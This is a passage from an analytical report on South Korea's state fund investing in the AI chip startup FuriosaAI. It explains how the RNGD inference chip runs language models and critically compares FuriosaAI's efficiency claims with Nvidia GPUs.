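But a fund of funds would have struggled to make an investment this large. The 17 private funds that had closed by December average about 420 billion won ($320 million) each. To match the state fund's investment, one of them would have had to put almost 90% of its money into FuriosaAI, which no prudent manager would do. Several could have invested together, but this would have taken longer to arrange. Kim Kitae, the commission official whom Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* calls the state fund's architect, said he wanted it to get past the limits of earlier government funds by making large direct investments possible.

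Song warned that support for mid-sized and large companies could lead to sanctions at the World Trade Organization. Under WTO subsidy rules, a government's purchase of shares counts as a benefit to the company only if it is inconsistent with the usual practice of private investors. The government justifies the fund as a source of money that private investors would not risk, which comes close to an admission that its purchases are inconsistent with that practice. FuriosaAI could answer that other investors paid for nearly half of the round, which would be a good defence if they bought on the same terms as the state.

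Supporters also expect state money to attract more private money. Asia Business Daily's *Growth Momentum Fueled by the National Growth Fund* describes a "K-certification" effect at Rebellions, in which foreign investors take the government's backing as a sign of quality. It is unknown whether this effect brought in any of FuriosaAI's foreign money.

### One shareholder in two rival companies

The state fund and the Export-Import Bank have both invested in FuriosaAI and Rebellions, two companies that design inference chips. The bank backed Rebellions through a project fund earlier in 2026.

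Backing two rivals is useful if nobody knows which will succeed, but they compete for the same engineers and many of the same customers. If one falls behind, the state will have to choose between putting in more money and accepting a loss on a company it called a national champion. Unlike private investors facing the same choice, it will have to defend its decision to voters.

Critics also warn that so much money chasing so few companies could push up valuations, as Asia Business Daily's *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations* reports. They say venture capital firms may take less care when somebody else bears part of the risk, a problem known as moral hazard. They recommend adding the money gradually and judging the fund by long-term results.

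Defenders answer that spreading money thinly would achieve little. Asia Business Daily's *Distinction Between Large and Small Companies Is Meaningless* reports that some speakers at a seminar called selection and concentration inevitable. They were defending support for large corporations, but the argument applies at least as well to chips, because a company with only half the money it needs to design a chip ends up without one. The argument is a stronger case for making large investments than for making two of them in the same market.

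### Political pressure and spending targets

The president visited FuriosaAI as a candidate, an industry minister held a meeting there, and the head of the commission toured the company two weeks before the committee voted. These visits do not prove that anyone pressured the committee. Officials would be expected to visit one of the few Korean companies making such chips, and the company had a working product. But a committee member who doubted the investment would have known that the government hoped the committee would approve it.

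The National Growth Fund's targets also put pressure on it to invest. It aimed to approve 30 trillion won ($23 billion) in 2026 and had reached 94% of that by late November. Park put the total above 32 trillion won a few days later. The government plans 40 trillion won ($30 billion) for 2027, a third more than the 2026 target, which will make it harder for the fund to turn companies down. Edaily's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reports growing calls to settle the fund's investment principles before expanding it.

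Seo Joonsik, an economics professor at Soongsil University, supports the fund but warned against haste in Asia Business Daily's *Expert Opinions from the Financial Investment Sector*. He compared the fund's task to irrigation, saying that a government in a hurry to supply water could fill somebody's swimming pool while the farmer goes without. In a November 2025 review for the National Assembly, Jung Myungho, a senior expert on the committee's staff, found that the commission had no detailed business plan for the fund, according to Asia Business Daily's *Detailed Plans and Budget Cuts Needed* (2025). In December, the commission published a plan for 2026.

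The Financial Services Commission has also admitted a weakness in how the fund finds companies. Its *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) says that Korea Development Bank and the big financial groups supply most of the candidates and tend to look at a company's finances more than its technology. The commission's remedy is a new body that includes venture capital and private equity firms. These firms know more about startups but may own shares in the companies they recommend, which is a good reason for the internal controls that Song wants.

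### Who bears the losses

If FuriosaAI failed, the state fund would still owe its bondholders the money it had borrowed. The 370 billion won is about 2.5% of the 15 trillion won originally planned for direct investments, so profits on other investments could cover the loss. Otherwise taxpayers would eventually cover it, through Korea Development Bank or the government's guarantee, at roughly 7,000 won ($5) for each person in the country.

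Individuals can also invest in the programme through a separate citizens' fund. The government absorbs the first losses, up to 20% of the fund, but Digital Today notes that investors could lose money beyond that point, and that many doubt a fund with policy aims can earn high returns.

The public at least shares in any success. If FuriosaAI listed at twice its current share price, the fund's shares would be worth about 740 billion won ($560 million). A grant would have helped FuriosaAI just as much, but all of that gain would have gone to its other shareholders.

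## How the RNGD chip runs a language model

The value of those shares depends heavily on RNGD, FuriosaAI's only chip for language models so far. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of its parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its input. When an operator starts a model on RNGD, the software copies the weights into the card's 48 gigabytes of HBM, where they stay until the operator stops the model. At one byte each, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 8 gigabytes, about 31 times the capacity of the processor's own memory, so the chip has to fetch them from HBM again every time it runs the model.

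### From prompt to answer

A user's prompt arrives complete, so the chip can process all its tokens together, in a stage called prefill. A language model is a stack of layers, and the chip fetches each layer's weights, applies them to every token in the prompt and moves to the next layer. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens, the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them.

*TCP* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), FuriosaAI's main technical paper on the chip, reports prefill times for Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. RNGD took 8 milliseconds for a prompt of 128 tokens and 65 milliseconds for one of 2,048. The long prompt had 16 times as many tokens but took only about eight times as long, because much of the time for the short prompt was spent fetching the weights.

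In each layer, a step called attention relates each token to the ones before it. The model calculates three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the result. The software keeps the keys and values in HBM, in a store called the KV cache, so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with every token of the conversation.

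In the decode stage, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The chip runs the newest token through every layer to get the next one, then repeats the process with that token. For a single user of the eight-billion-parameter model, it reads all 8 gigabytes of weights for every token it produces.

### The card and the server

FuriosaAI sells RNGD as a single card and in a server with eight cards. The server figures below come from FuriosaAI's *Furiosa NXT RNGD Server*, except for on-chip memory, which is the single-card figure multiplied by eight.

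| | One RNGD card | Eight-card server |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations a second | 1,024 trillion | 8,192 trillion |
| 8-bit operations a second | 512 trillion | 4,096 trillion |
| 16-bit operations a second | 256 trillion | 2,048 trillion |
| HBM3 | 48 GB | 384 GB |
| Speed of the HBM3 | 1.5 TB a second | 12 TB a second |
| On-chip memory | 256 MB | 2 GB |
| Power | 180 W | 3,000 W |

Based on the circuit counts in Kim and colleagues' paper, the chip can multiply 262,144 pairs of 8-bit numbers in each cycle, and it runs at a billion cycles a second. Each multiplication comes with an addition, which counts as a second operation, so the total is about 524 trillion operations a second, slightly more than the advertised 512 trillion.

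The eight cards account for 1,440 of the server's 3,000 watts. The rest powers two AMD processors, a terabyte of ordinary memory, storage, networking and cooling. A customer therefore has to supply about twice the cards' rated power.

FuriosaAI's developer documentation still gives the card's original rating of 150 watts. In a 2025 *IEEE Micro* article, FuriosaAI reported that the card drew 181 watts while running Llama 3.1 8B, including 159 watts for the chip. The new rating of 180 watts is close to that total, so it probably reflects the whole card's power use rather than an increase in the chip's.

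### Why memory sets the speed of decode

For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. With one user and one byte per weight, the two parts of the job take very different amounts of time:

- fetching the weights: 8 GB ÷ 1,500 GB a second = 5.3 milliseconds
- doing the arithmetic: 16 billion operations ÷ 512 trillion a second = 0.03 milliseconds

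At 5.3 milliseconds per token, the user gets at most about 187 tokens a second. The multipliers are in use for less than 1% of that time, so adding more of them would make almost no difference. The limit is faster than anyone reads, but it matters for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take at least 53 seconds.

At two bytes per weight, the limit falls to about 94 tokens a second. The ready-compiled Llama 3.1 8B that FuriosaAI offered for version 2026.1 of its software had this lower limit because it stored the weights as 16-bit numbers. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK Release 2026.4.0* (2026) added 8-bit versions of that model and of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

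An operator can make better use of the multipliers by serving several users at once, because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to the newest token of every user in the batch. The HBM delivers 1.5 trillion one-byte weights a second, and each weight needs two operations per token, so keeping up with the memory takes 3 trillion operations a second for each token in the batch. The chip can do 512 trillion operations a second, which is enough for about 170 tokens. Memory limits the speed until the batch reaches that size, after which arithmetic does.

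The result of this calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a model twice as large takes twice as long to fetch and needs twice as much arithmetic. In the ideal case, 170 users of the eight-billion-parameter model would each still get about 187 tokens a second, for a total of roughly 32,000.

Sharing each fetch among users also saves electricity. Moving a number from HBM to the processor takes far more energy than multiplying it, because the signal has to travel between chips instead of along the microscopic wires inside a multiplier. If the card drew its full 180 watts, serving one user at 187 tokens a second would take almost a joule per token. Serving 32 users, each at the same speed, with the same total power would take 0.03 joules per token. FuriosaAI's *Tensor Contraction Processor, architected in the shape of AI* describes data movement as the biggest factor in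 performance per watt.

### Long conversations

The ideal case ignores the KV cache. The chip can read the weights once for several users, but it has to read each user's cache separately because their conversations differ. For every token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers in the cache, which take up about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. A 2,000-token conversation needs about a quarter of a gigabyte, and a 128,000-token conversation, about the longest the model accepts, needs almost 17 gigabytes.

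| Llama 3.1 8B on one card, one byte per weight | Data read per token for each user's answer | Most tokens a second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| One user, very short conversation | 8 GB | 187 |
| One user, 128,000 tokens | 25 GB | 60 |
| 150 users, 2,000 tokens each | 47 GB, read once for the whole batch | 32 |

In the last row, the conversations fill nearly all of the card's memory before the batch reaches 170. The card generates about 4,800 tokens a second in total, less than a sixth of the ideal 32,000, and memory is still the limit. FuriosaAI's early measurement for this model, 3,265 tokens a second, is much closer to 4,800 than to 32,000. Kim and colleagues also found that decode slowed down once the batch or the conversations grew large enough for the KV cache to add much traffic.

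Storing the cache at one byte per number would halve its size. Some newer models also shrink it by limiting many of their layers to the most recent part of the conversation. FuriosaAI's 2026.4 software can move parts of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, though the company still labels the feature experimental. The chip must copy the data back before using it, but that is quicker than processing the old text again. Copying back the cache for 2,000 tokens takes about 4 milliseconds at the card's connection speed of 64 gigabytes a second in each direction.

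### Models too big for one card

A 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it takes at least two cards. Together they have 96 gigabytes, which leaves 26 for KV caches and everything else. At two bytes per weight the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Three cards could hold it with only 4 gigabytes to spare, so an operator would need a fourth.

If each of the two cards holds half of every layer, both can read at once, and their combined read rate of 3 terabytes a second allows one user about 43 tokens a second. If one card holds the first half of the layers and the other holds the rest, they have to take turns on each token, and the limit is 21 tokens a second.

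Splitting every layer is faster, but the cards must then exchange results twice per layer. They can send up to 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, about a twenty-third of the speed of their own memory. To generate one token with Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, each card sends about 2.6 megabytes, which takes 0.04 milliseconds plus a small delay for each exchange. During prefill, each card sends about 5 gigabytes for a 2,000-token prompt, which takes about 80 milliseconds, compared with about 270 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The software can hide some of the sending time by having the cards calculate while they send.

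FuriosaAI says it has validated a model with 236 billion parameters on four cards, which have 192 gigabytes of memory in total. At one byte per weight, the model would need 236 gigabytes and would not fit. FuriosaAI's published version of K-EXAONE, a Korean model of that size from LG, uses 4-bit weights, which reduce it to roughly 130 gigabytes.

K-EXAONE is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights, about 23 billion, for each token. The chip therefore reads far less data to generate one user's tokens than the model's total size implies. In a batch, though, different tokens use different weights, so fewer tokens share each fetch from memory.

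Speculative decoding can exceed the 187-token limit for one user. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in a single pass. If three predictions are right, reading the weights once produces at least three tokens. The 2026.4 software supports this experimentally, but not together with several other features, including KV cache offloading. Ordinary decoding runs somewhat below every limit given here because no memory delivers its full rated speed all the time.

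### A contraction worked by hand

FuriosaAI calls RNGD's design a tensor contraction processor. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, such as a list, which has one, or a table, which has two. The chip contracts two tensors by multiplying their matching numbers along a shared axis and adding up the products.

For example, two users have each sent two tokens, and the model describes each token with two numbers, called features. The input has three axes: user, token and feature. The weights have a feature axis and an output axis:

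| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 3 |

For each token, the chip multiplies both features by their weights and adds the products.

| User | Token | Features | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1, 2 | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 | 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 |
| A | Second | 3, 0 | 3×1 + 0×2 = 3 | 3×4 + 0×3 = 12 |
| B | First | 0, 5 | 0×1 + 5×2 = 10 | 0×4 + 5×3 = 15 |
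| B | Second | 2, 1 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | 2×4 + 1×3 = 11 |

The result has a user axis, a token axis and an output axis. Kim and colleagues write this operation as ble,ef→blf. The chip sums over e, the feature axis, because it appears in both inputs but not in the output. Ordinary matrix multiplication is the same operation with two axes in each input.

*Hello, TCP!*, a chapter of FuriosaAI's programming manual, breaks every contraction into three steps: broadcast, multiply and reduce. Here the chip broadcasts the four weights to all four tokens, multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and reduces the products to eight sums. It uses each weight in four multiplications. A chip would need 16 fetches if it fetched a weight for every multiplication, but only four if it kept each weight for reuse.

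### What RNGD keeps whole

In his Hot Chips presentation *RNGD*, Paik (2024) argued that contraction is the core computation of deep learning. According to the technology site ServeTheHome, he showed that it made up more than 99% of the arithmetic in BERT, an early language model. That supports building a chip around contraction, although its share of the running time may differ from its share of the arithmetic.

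A GPU would compute the same eight numbers in the example. Its software would arrange the four tokens in a table with four rows, then split the work into blocks of the sizes its matrix circuits accept. Google's TPU also works on fixed blocks, and Paik compared RNGD with a 128-by-128 TPU circuit.

The block size is a compromise between wasted capacity and data movement. A circuit that takes 128 rows at a time uses only about 6% of its capacity when eight rows of data arrive. Smaller blocks waste less, but the chip has to move data more often because each number is used in fewer multiplications per fetch. Inference makes the choice harder because the number of users and the length of their texts keep changing.

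RNGD combines many small units in different ways. The chip has eight processing elements, each with 64 working slices and a spare in case of a manufacturing defect. Each slice has 512 kilobytes of memory and eight dot-product engines, which multiply two lists of numbers and add up the products. A network connects the slices, and software can change the connections for each contraction so that many slices work on the same stream of data or split into groups that handle separate tasks.

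Kim and colleagues give an example from attention in which 16 slices process a text of 256 tokens. Each slice holds the keys of 16 tokens. The chip reads one query from a slice's memory and sends it to the eight dot-product engines, which compare it with eight keys. In the next cycle, the engines compare the same query with the slice's other eight keys. The network then passes the query from slice to slice until all 16 have used it. The chip therefore reads the query from memory only once for all 256 comparisons.

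Further circuits in each slice apply the other operations a model needs, such as turning attention scores into proportions. They can take results straight from the dot-product engines, so the results don't have to go back to memory first. The slices' main on-chip memories can together supply about 65 terabytes a second, more than 40 times as much as the HBM. FuriosaAI advertises an on-chip figure of 384 terabytes a second, which probably includes the small registers next to the multipliers.

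The compiler has to split any contraction that is too large for the on-chip memory, and RNGD still uses fixed blocks at the lowest level. Each dot-product engine takes 64 8-bit numbers at a time, so a list whose length isn't a multiple of 64 leaves part of the engine idle. But these blocks are small, and the software has more freedom in combining them than on a GPU. GPU programmers also work hard to reuse data on the chip, so the difference between the designs is one of degree.

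The design can't avoid the main bottleneck in decode either. With one user, the chip reads each weight from memory for only one token, so any chip with 1.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth has the same limit of 187 tokens a second. Flexible reuse helps most in prefill, in attention and with larger batches. It can also reduce the power the chip uses while it waits for memory, by moving less data within the chip.

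### What the compiler decides

For each contraction, the compiler chooses which part of each tensor goes into which slice, and in what order the chip works through the axes. In the hand-worked example, the chip could keep the weights in place and send the tokens past them, or do the opposite. Both orders give the same answer, but they move different amounts of data.

The best choice for one operation can be bad for the next. If a contraction leaves its results in an arrangement that the next one can't use, the compiler has to add a step to rearrange them, which takes time and power. The compiler therefore has to plan for the whole model at once.

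The compiler compares its options by estimating how long each would take and how much power it would use. FuriosaAI says these estimates are accurate because the chip carries out a fixed plan, whereas a GPU makes many decisions about scheduling and data storage while it runs. Kim and colleagues showed that two plans for one attention layer could take the same time but use noticeably different amounts of power. The power figures were estimates from chip-design software, not measurements of a finished chip.

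The compiler also schedules the chip to fetch weights while it does arithmetic. For the largest part of each Llama 2 layer, the compiler divides the weights into thirds, and the chip fetches one third while it works with another. The two jobs together then take only as long as the longer one. In decode with few users, reading the memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so it still determines the time per token.

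Better planning has made the same hardware more efficient. According to FuriosaAI's notes for the 2026.4 software release, tokens per second per watt rose by 2% to 138% across 18 models compared with the previous version. The largest gain was for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so the older software had reached less than half the efficiency the chip could achieve with that model. Some of the older figures came from early beta tests, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

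### PyTorch and the work a new model needs

Most developers build models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. In 2024, Paik presented a system that recorded a PyTorch model's operations and compiled them for RNGD. In a blog post that year, FuriosaAI said the compiler could deploy and optimise new models automatically, even those with novel architectures.

FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK Release 2026.3.0* (2026) describes a serious weakness in that approach. The recording step broke each matrix multiplication into smaller operations, even though the hardware was designed to keep it whole. The compiler then had to recognise the original multiplication before optimising it.

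In June 2026 the company introduced Tensor Contraction Language (TCL). Programmers use it in Python to describe the contractions a model needs, and the compiler decides how to run them. The resulting pieces of code, called kernels, can be combined and reused, so models with the same kind of attention can share one attention kernel. FuriosaAI removed its earlier method for language models in version 2026.4.

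The work that a new model needs now depends on how much it differs from those FuriosaAI already supports:

| Change to the model | Work needed |
|---|---|
| New weights only, as after fine-tuning | Usually none, because the existing compiled program still fits |
| Different size or number format within a supported family | Compile a new program |
| New architecture | Write the missing kernels, then compile, test and tune |

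Compiling can be slow because the tool prepares separate kernels for many combinations of batch size and text length. The example for an eight-billion-parameter model in FuriosaAI's *Furiosa Executable Bundles (FXB)* has 151 entries. By default, the tool reports a kernel as slow only after 15 minutes. But an operator needs to compile a model only once and can then copy the result to other servers. FuriosaAI also publishes precompiled programs for popular models.

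A model with a new architecture is harder to run on RNGD. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK 2026.3* (2026) says users can compile their own models if the models belong to a supported family. The company's *Furiosa Software* page says new models run well without hand-written kernels, which is hard to reconcile with a system built from kernels that somebody has to write. Reusing those kernels reduces the work for each new architecture but doesn't remove it.

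FuriosaAI's *Supported Models* lists 29 models that the company actively validates. All of them run and give correct results, but FuriosaAI has finished tuning the performance of only 14. The list includes models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, LG and Upstage, but none from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open models are popular.

Switching is easier for the applications that use a model. RNGD's server software accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service and has a Python interface compatible with vLLM, a popular program for running models on GPUs. A company with a chatbot built on either may need to change little more than the address it sends requests to.

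Programmers who want more control can write kernels at a lower level and decide themselves where the data goes. FuriosaAI says its manual for this is mainly meant to help people guide an AI agent in writing the code. The manual's introductory chapter still lacks the promised examples for attention and for matrices too large for the on-chip memory, two things every large language model needs.

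## How RNGD compares with Nvidia's chips

RNGD should need less power than a GPU for the same work, and FuriosaAI has published several comparisons with Nvidia cards to support that. The company ran most of the tests itself. LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE language models for the Korean conglomerate LG, ran one while deciding whether to adopt the chip. Lablup, a Korean company whose software manages AI servers, worked with FuriosaAI on another. None of the results is an official MLPerf score.

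| Test | Model and number format | Nvidia card (year it came out) | Cards on each side | Speed required for each user | RNGD's published lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI, August 2024 | GPT-J 6B, 8-bit | L40S (2023) | 1 | Not stated | 1.6 times per watt |
| LG AI Research, July 2025 | EXAONE 3.5, format not stated | Probably A100 (2020) | Not stated | Set by LG, not published | 2.25 times per watt |
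| FuriosaAI, server datasheet | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | H100 (2022) | A 15 kW rack | Not stated | 1.5 or 3.5 times per rack |
| FuriosaAI, April 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | RTX PRO 6000 (2025) | 4 | 20–40 tokens a second | 1.8 to 2 times per kilowatt |
| FuriosaAI and Lablup, August 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (2025) | 4 | Not stated | 1.3 to 1.5 times per watt |

### The tests against older Nvidia cards

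At Hot Chips in 2024, Paik reported that one RNGD card handled 11.5 queries a second at 185 watts, and one Nvidia L40S handled 12.3 at 320 watts. The Nvidia card was 7% faster but drew 73% more power. Both ran GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, in a scenario from the MLPerf tests. FuriosaAI marked the scores "Unverified by MLPerf".

LG's test is stronger evidence because LG was choosing hardware for its own services. LG ran versions of EXAONE 3.5 with 7.8 billion and 32 billion parameters, using context lengths of about 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. FuriosaAI announced that RNGD had delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of LG's GPU system, but it didn't name the GPU. In its funding announcement later that month, FuriosaAI called LG's hardware "legacy GPUs". Its current product page lists a 2.3-fold advantage over the A100 for EXAONE, so LG probably used the A100 in its test.

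The A100 was five years old by then, and Nvidia had released two newer generations of chips. The result shows what LG could gain by replacing its existing hardware, but it is little help to a company choosing between RNGD and a new Nvidia card.

In LG's single-user test, four RNGD cards ran the 32-billion-parameter model at 60 tokens a second with the shorter texts and 50 with the longer ones. The cards' combined memory bandwidth would allow at most 94 tokens a second at two bytes per weight, or 187 at one byte, so the software was well short of the hardware's limit in either format.

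FuriosaAI claimed a larger advantage, 3.75 times as many tokens, for a full rack with a fixed power limit. Rack comparisons can exaggerate a difference in efficiency because an operator can install only whole servers. The company's server datasheet compares RNGD with three Nvidia cards on Llama 3.1 8B in enough detail to separate this effect from the difference in efficiency. The last column shows each rack's output divided by its number of servers.

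| Card | Servers in a 15 kW rack | Tokens a second per rack | Tokens a second per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNGD | 5 | 49,412 | 9,882 |
| H100 PCIe | 3 | 32,957 | 10,986 |
| L40S | 3 | 18,425 | 6,142 |
| H100 SXM | 1 | 14,095 | 14,095 |

FuriosaAI advertises the 3.5-fold lead over the H100 SXM, the more powerful version of Nvidia's H100. But a single H100 SXM server was 43% faster than a single RNGD server. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a 15-kilowatt rack can power only one, leaving almost a third of its capacity unused. A 21-kilowatt rack could power two of them or seven RNGD servers, which would reduce RNGD's lead to about 2.5 times. RNGD's lead over the H100 PCIe, which fits the 15-kilowatt limit better, was 1.5 times.

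### Twice as many users per kilowatt

When FuriosaAI announced its Series D, it said that RNGD matched the RTX PRO 6000's throughput card for card and served twice as many users per kilowatt. The efficiency claim comes from FuriosaAI's *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (April 2026). The company ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model on four cards of each kind and counted how many users each system could serve at once with a minimum speed for every user. RNGD served 1.8 times as many users per kilowatt at 20 tokens a second, 1.9 times as many at 30 and twice as many at 40.

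Counting users this way makes the result very sensitive to the minimum speed. With 32 users, the four RNGD cards produced about 750 tokens a second in February and about 1,100 in March, after a software update. Each user's share rose from 23 tokens a second to 34. If the minimum is 30 tokens a second, the cards were too slow for all 32 users before the update and fast enough after it. FuriosaAI therefore reported that capacity had risen 8.2-fold, from 5.8 users to 47.5, although throughput with 32 users had risen by less than 50%.

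A second version of the post, FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026), has the same date but uses a different range of minimum speeds, from 30 to 50 tokens a second. RNGD's lead per kilowatt ranges from 2.2 to 7.4 times. The lead is largest at 50 tokens a second, a minimum the Nvidia cards could meet for only a few users. FuriosaAI's engineers had tuned the software for this model and for small groups of users, so the test suited RNGD in both versions.

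FuriosaAI's figures are also inconsistent. The company says a 15-kilowatt rack can serve 474 users at 30 tokens a second with RNGD and 187 with the RTX PRO 6000. That is about 95 users for each RNGD server and 94 for each Nvidia server, so RNGD's advantage comes entirely from fitting five 3-kilowatt servers into the rack instead of two 6.6-kilowatt ones. Those figures work out to 2.2 times as many users per kilowatt for RNGD, but FuriosaAI's newer post gives 1.9. The company has not explained the difference.

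RNGD also started its answers sooner. At the 30-token limit, its first token took 1.1 to 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.7 to 4.4 seconds for the Nvidia cards. Chatbot users would probably notice this difference more than one between 30 and 40 tokens a second, since both are faster than people can read.

An exhibitor page for the trade fair IFA Berlin calls the 1.8-to-2-fold result independent, but FuriosaAI named no outside tester. Rojas (2026), in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*, treated the result as a company claim and noted that the Nvidia card was a workstation-class part, below Nvidia's top data-centre products. Nvidia also sells a server edition of the card, and Lablup used that edition in its test.

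### A smaller lead in measured power

Lablup's test gives the best available estimate of how much electricity RNGD saves. FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) summarises the results, again for Qwen3-32B on four cards of each kind. RNGD reached 95% of the Nvidia system's throughput with 256 simultaneous requests. It drew 30% to 44% less power across the test and produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per watt.

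The power ratings in the April posts imply a bigger saving of 55%, from 6.6 kilowatts to 3. The Nvidia cards probably drew less than their 600-watt maximum, as GPUs often do while they wait for memory. The ratings determine how many servers fit in a rack, because an operator has to plan for the most they could draw. The electricity bill depends on what they actually draw, so the smaller saving applies to it.

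Lablup isn't neutral, because it has built support for RNGD into Backend.AI, the software used in the test. But Backend.AI also manages GPUs, so Lablup has less reason than FuriosaAI to favour RNGD. The Nvidia cards ran without Backend.AI, which should have helped them slightly if it made any difference.

FuriosaAI has since repeated its comparison with newer software on both sides. On its current product page, it claims up to twice the output per kilowatt, and 1.66 times at 37 tokens a second per user. It measured the speeds but again used the servers' rated power.

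All the Qwen tests used 8-bit numbers, although the RTX PRO 6000 can also calculate with 4-bit ones. The cloud company Akamai found the card was 1.32 times as fast in the 4-bit format. If Qwen3-32B gained as much and RNGD stayed at 8 bits, RNGD's lead in Lablup's test would almost disappear. But RNGD can also use 4-bit weights, and less precise numbers may make a model's answers worse. A fair 4-bit comparison would have to check the quality of the answers on both chips.

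### Per watt, per card and per dollar

Much of RNGD's advantage over the RTX PRO 6000 comes from its memory. Memory speed limits how fast a card can generate text for small and medium-sized groups of users, so memory speed per watt is a rough measure of how efficiently it does so. RNGD's memory speed is 1,500 gigabytes a second at 180 watts, or 8.3 gigabytes a second per watt. JarvisLabs' *What NVFP4 Gets You on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* gives the memory speeds of the RTX PRO 6000 and the H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The table also includes the B200, a newer data-centre GPU from Nvidia.

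| Card | Memory speed (GB a second) | Maximum power (watts) | GB a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNGD | 1,500 | 180 | 8.3 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1,600 | 600 | 2.7 |
| H200 | 4,800 | 700 | 6.9 |
| B200 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |

RNGD has three times the memory speed per watt of the RTX PRO 6000, which uses GDDR7, a cheaper type of memory made for graphics cards. The H200 and B200 use HBM, as RNGD does. RNGD's lead is 21% over the H200 and only 4% over the B200. FuriosaAI therefore compares RNGD with an Nvidia card that is weak on this measure. It says it chose the card because customers running models of this size considered it the best value, which is a good reason if true.

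Including price can change the ranking again. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell cost $13,250 in June, 55% more than its original price, according to *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* (Liu, 2026). By September it cost $16,000, according to *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers* (Parvez, 2026). FuriosaAI doesn't publish a price for RNGD, so the last two rows below use invented prices. The other rows come from Lablup's test, and the Nvidia card scores 100 on every measure.

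| Measure | RNGD | RTX PRO 6000 | Better card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per card, 256 requests | 95 | 100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Throughput per watt | 130–150 | 100 | RNGD |
| Throughput per dollar, if RNGD costs $12,000 | 127 | 100 | RNGD |
| Throughput per dollar, if RNGD costs $18,000 | 84 | 100 | RTX PRO 6000 |

At $15,200, RNGD would match the Nvidia card's value for money, counting only the purchase price. In June the break-even price was about $12,600, so Nvidia's price rise lets FuriosaAI charge roughly $2,600 more per card without RNGD becoming worse value.

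Electricity makes little difference to the cost comparison. In an example from FuriosaAI's April post, a company has to serve 2,000 people at once at 40 tokens a second. It needs either 44 RNGD servers, which together draw 132 kilowatts, or 49 Nvidia servers, which draw 323. If the servers ran at full power all year and electricity cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the company would save about $168,000 a year with RNGD. That is less than 3% of the price of the 392 Nvidia cards, which would cost about $6.3 million.

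FuriosaAI claimed in *RENEGADE 2026 Summit* (2026) that RNGD cuts total cost of ownership by 30% or more. Most of that saving would have to come from cheaper cards or avoided building work, since the same example needs 9 racks for RNGD and 25 for Nvidia. RNGD's price therefore matters much more than its efficiency to a customer with plenty of spare power. A customer that can't get more power into its building may care far more about how many users each kilowatt can serve.

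### What Nvidia sells for inference

The RTX PRO 6000 is near the bottom of Nvidia's data-centre range. The systems at the top fill a rack and use fast links to make 72 GPUs work as one. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon* reports that the first Blackwell version, the GB200 NVL72, had up to 30 times the throughput of an eight-GPU H200 system in MLPerf's test of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that gain came from having nine times as many GPUs, and each GPU was a little more than three times as fast. Llama 3.1 405B needs 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, so it would not fit in an eight-card RNGD server, which has 384 gigabytes.

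Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newer GB300 NVL72 delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to the company's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Nvidia claims a further gain of up to 30 times for its successor, Vera Rubin NVL72. Like FuriosaAI's 7.4, these figures are the best points on a curve. The Vera Rubin results were also early, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

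None of FuriosaAI's comparisons includes the B200, the GB300 or Vera Rubin. In the datasheet, RNGD's lead over the H100 was 1.5 to 3.5 times on a small model, while Nvidia reports a lead of up to 15 times over the same generation on a very large one. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but RNGD probably uses more power per token than Nvidia's rack systems on the largest models. Linking 72 GPUs helps much less on a model that fits on one, such as Qwen3-32B.

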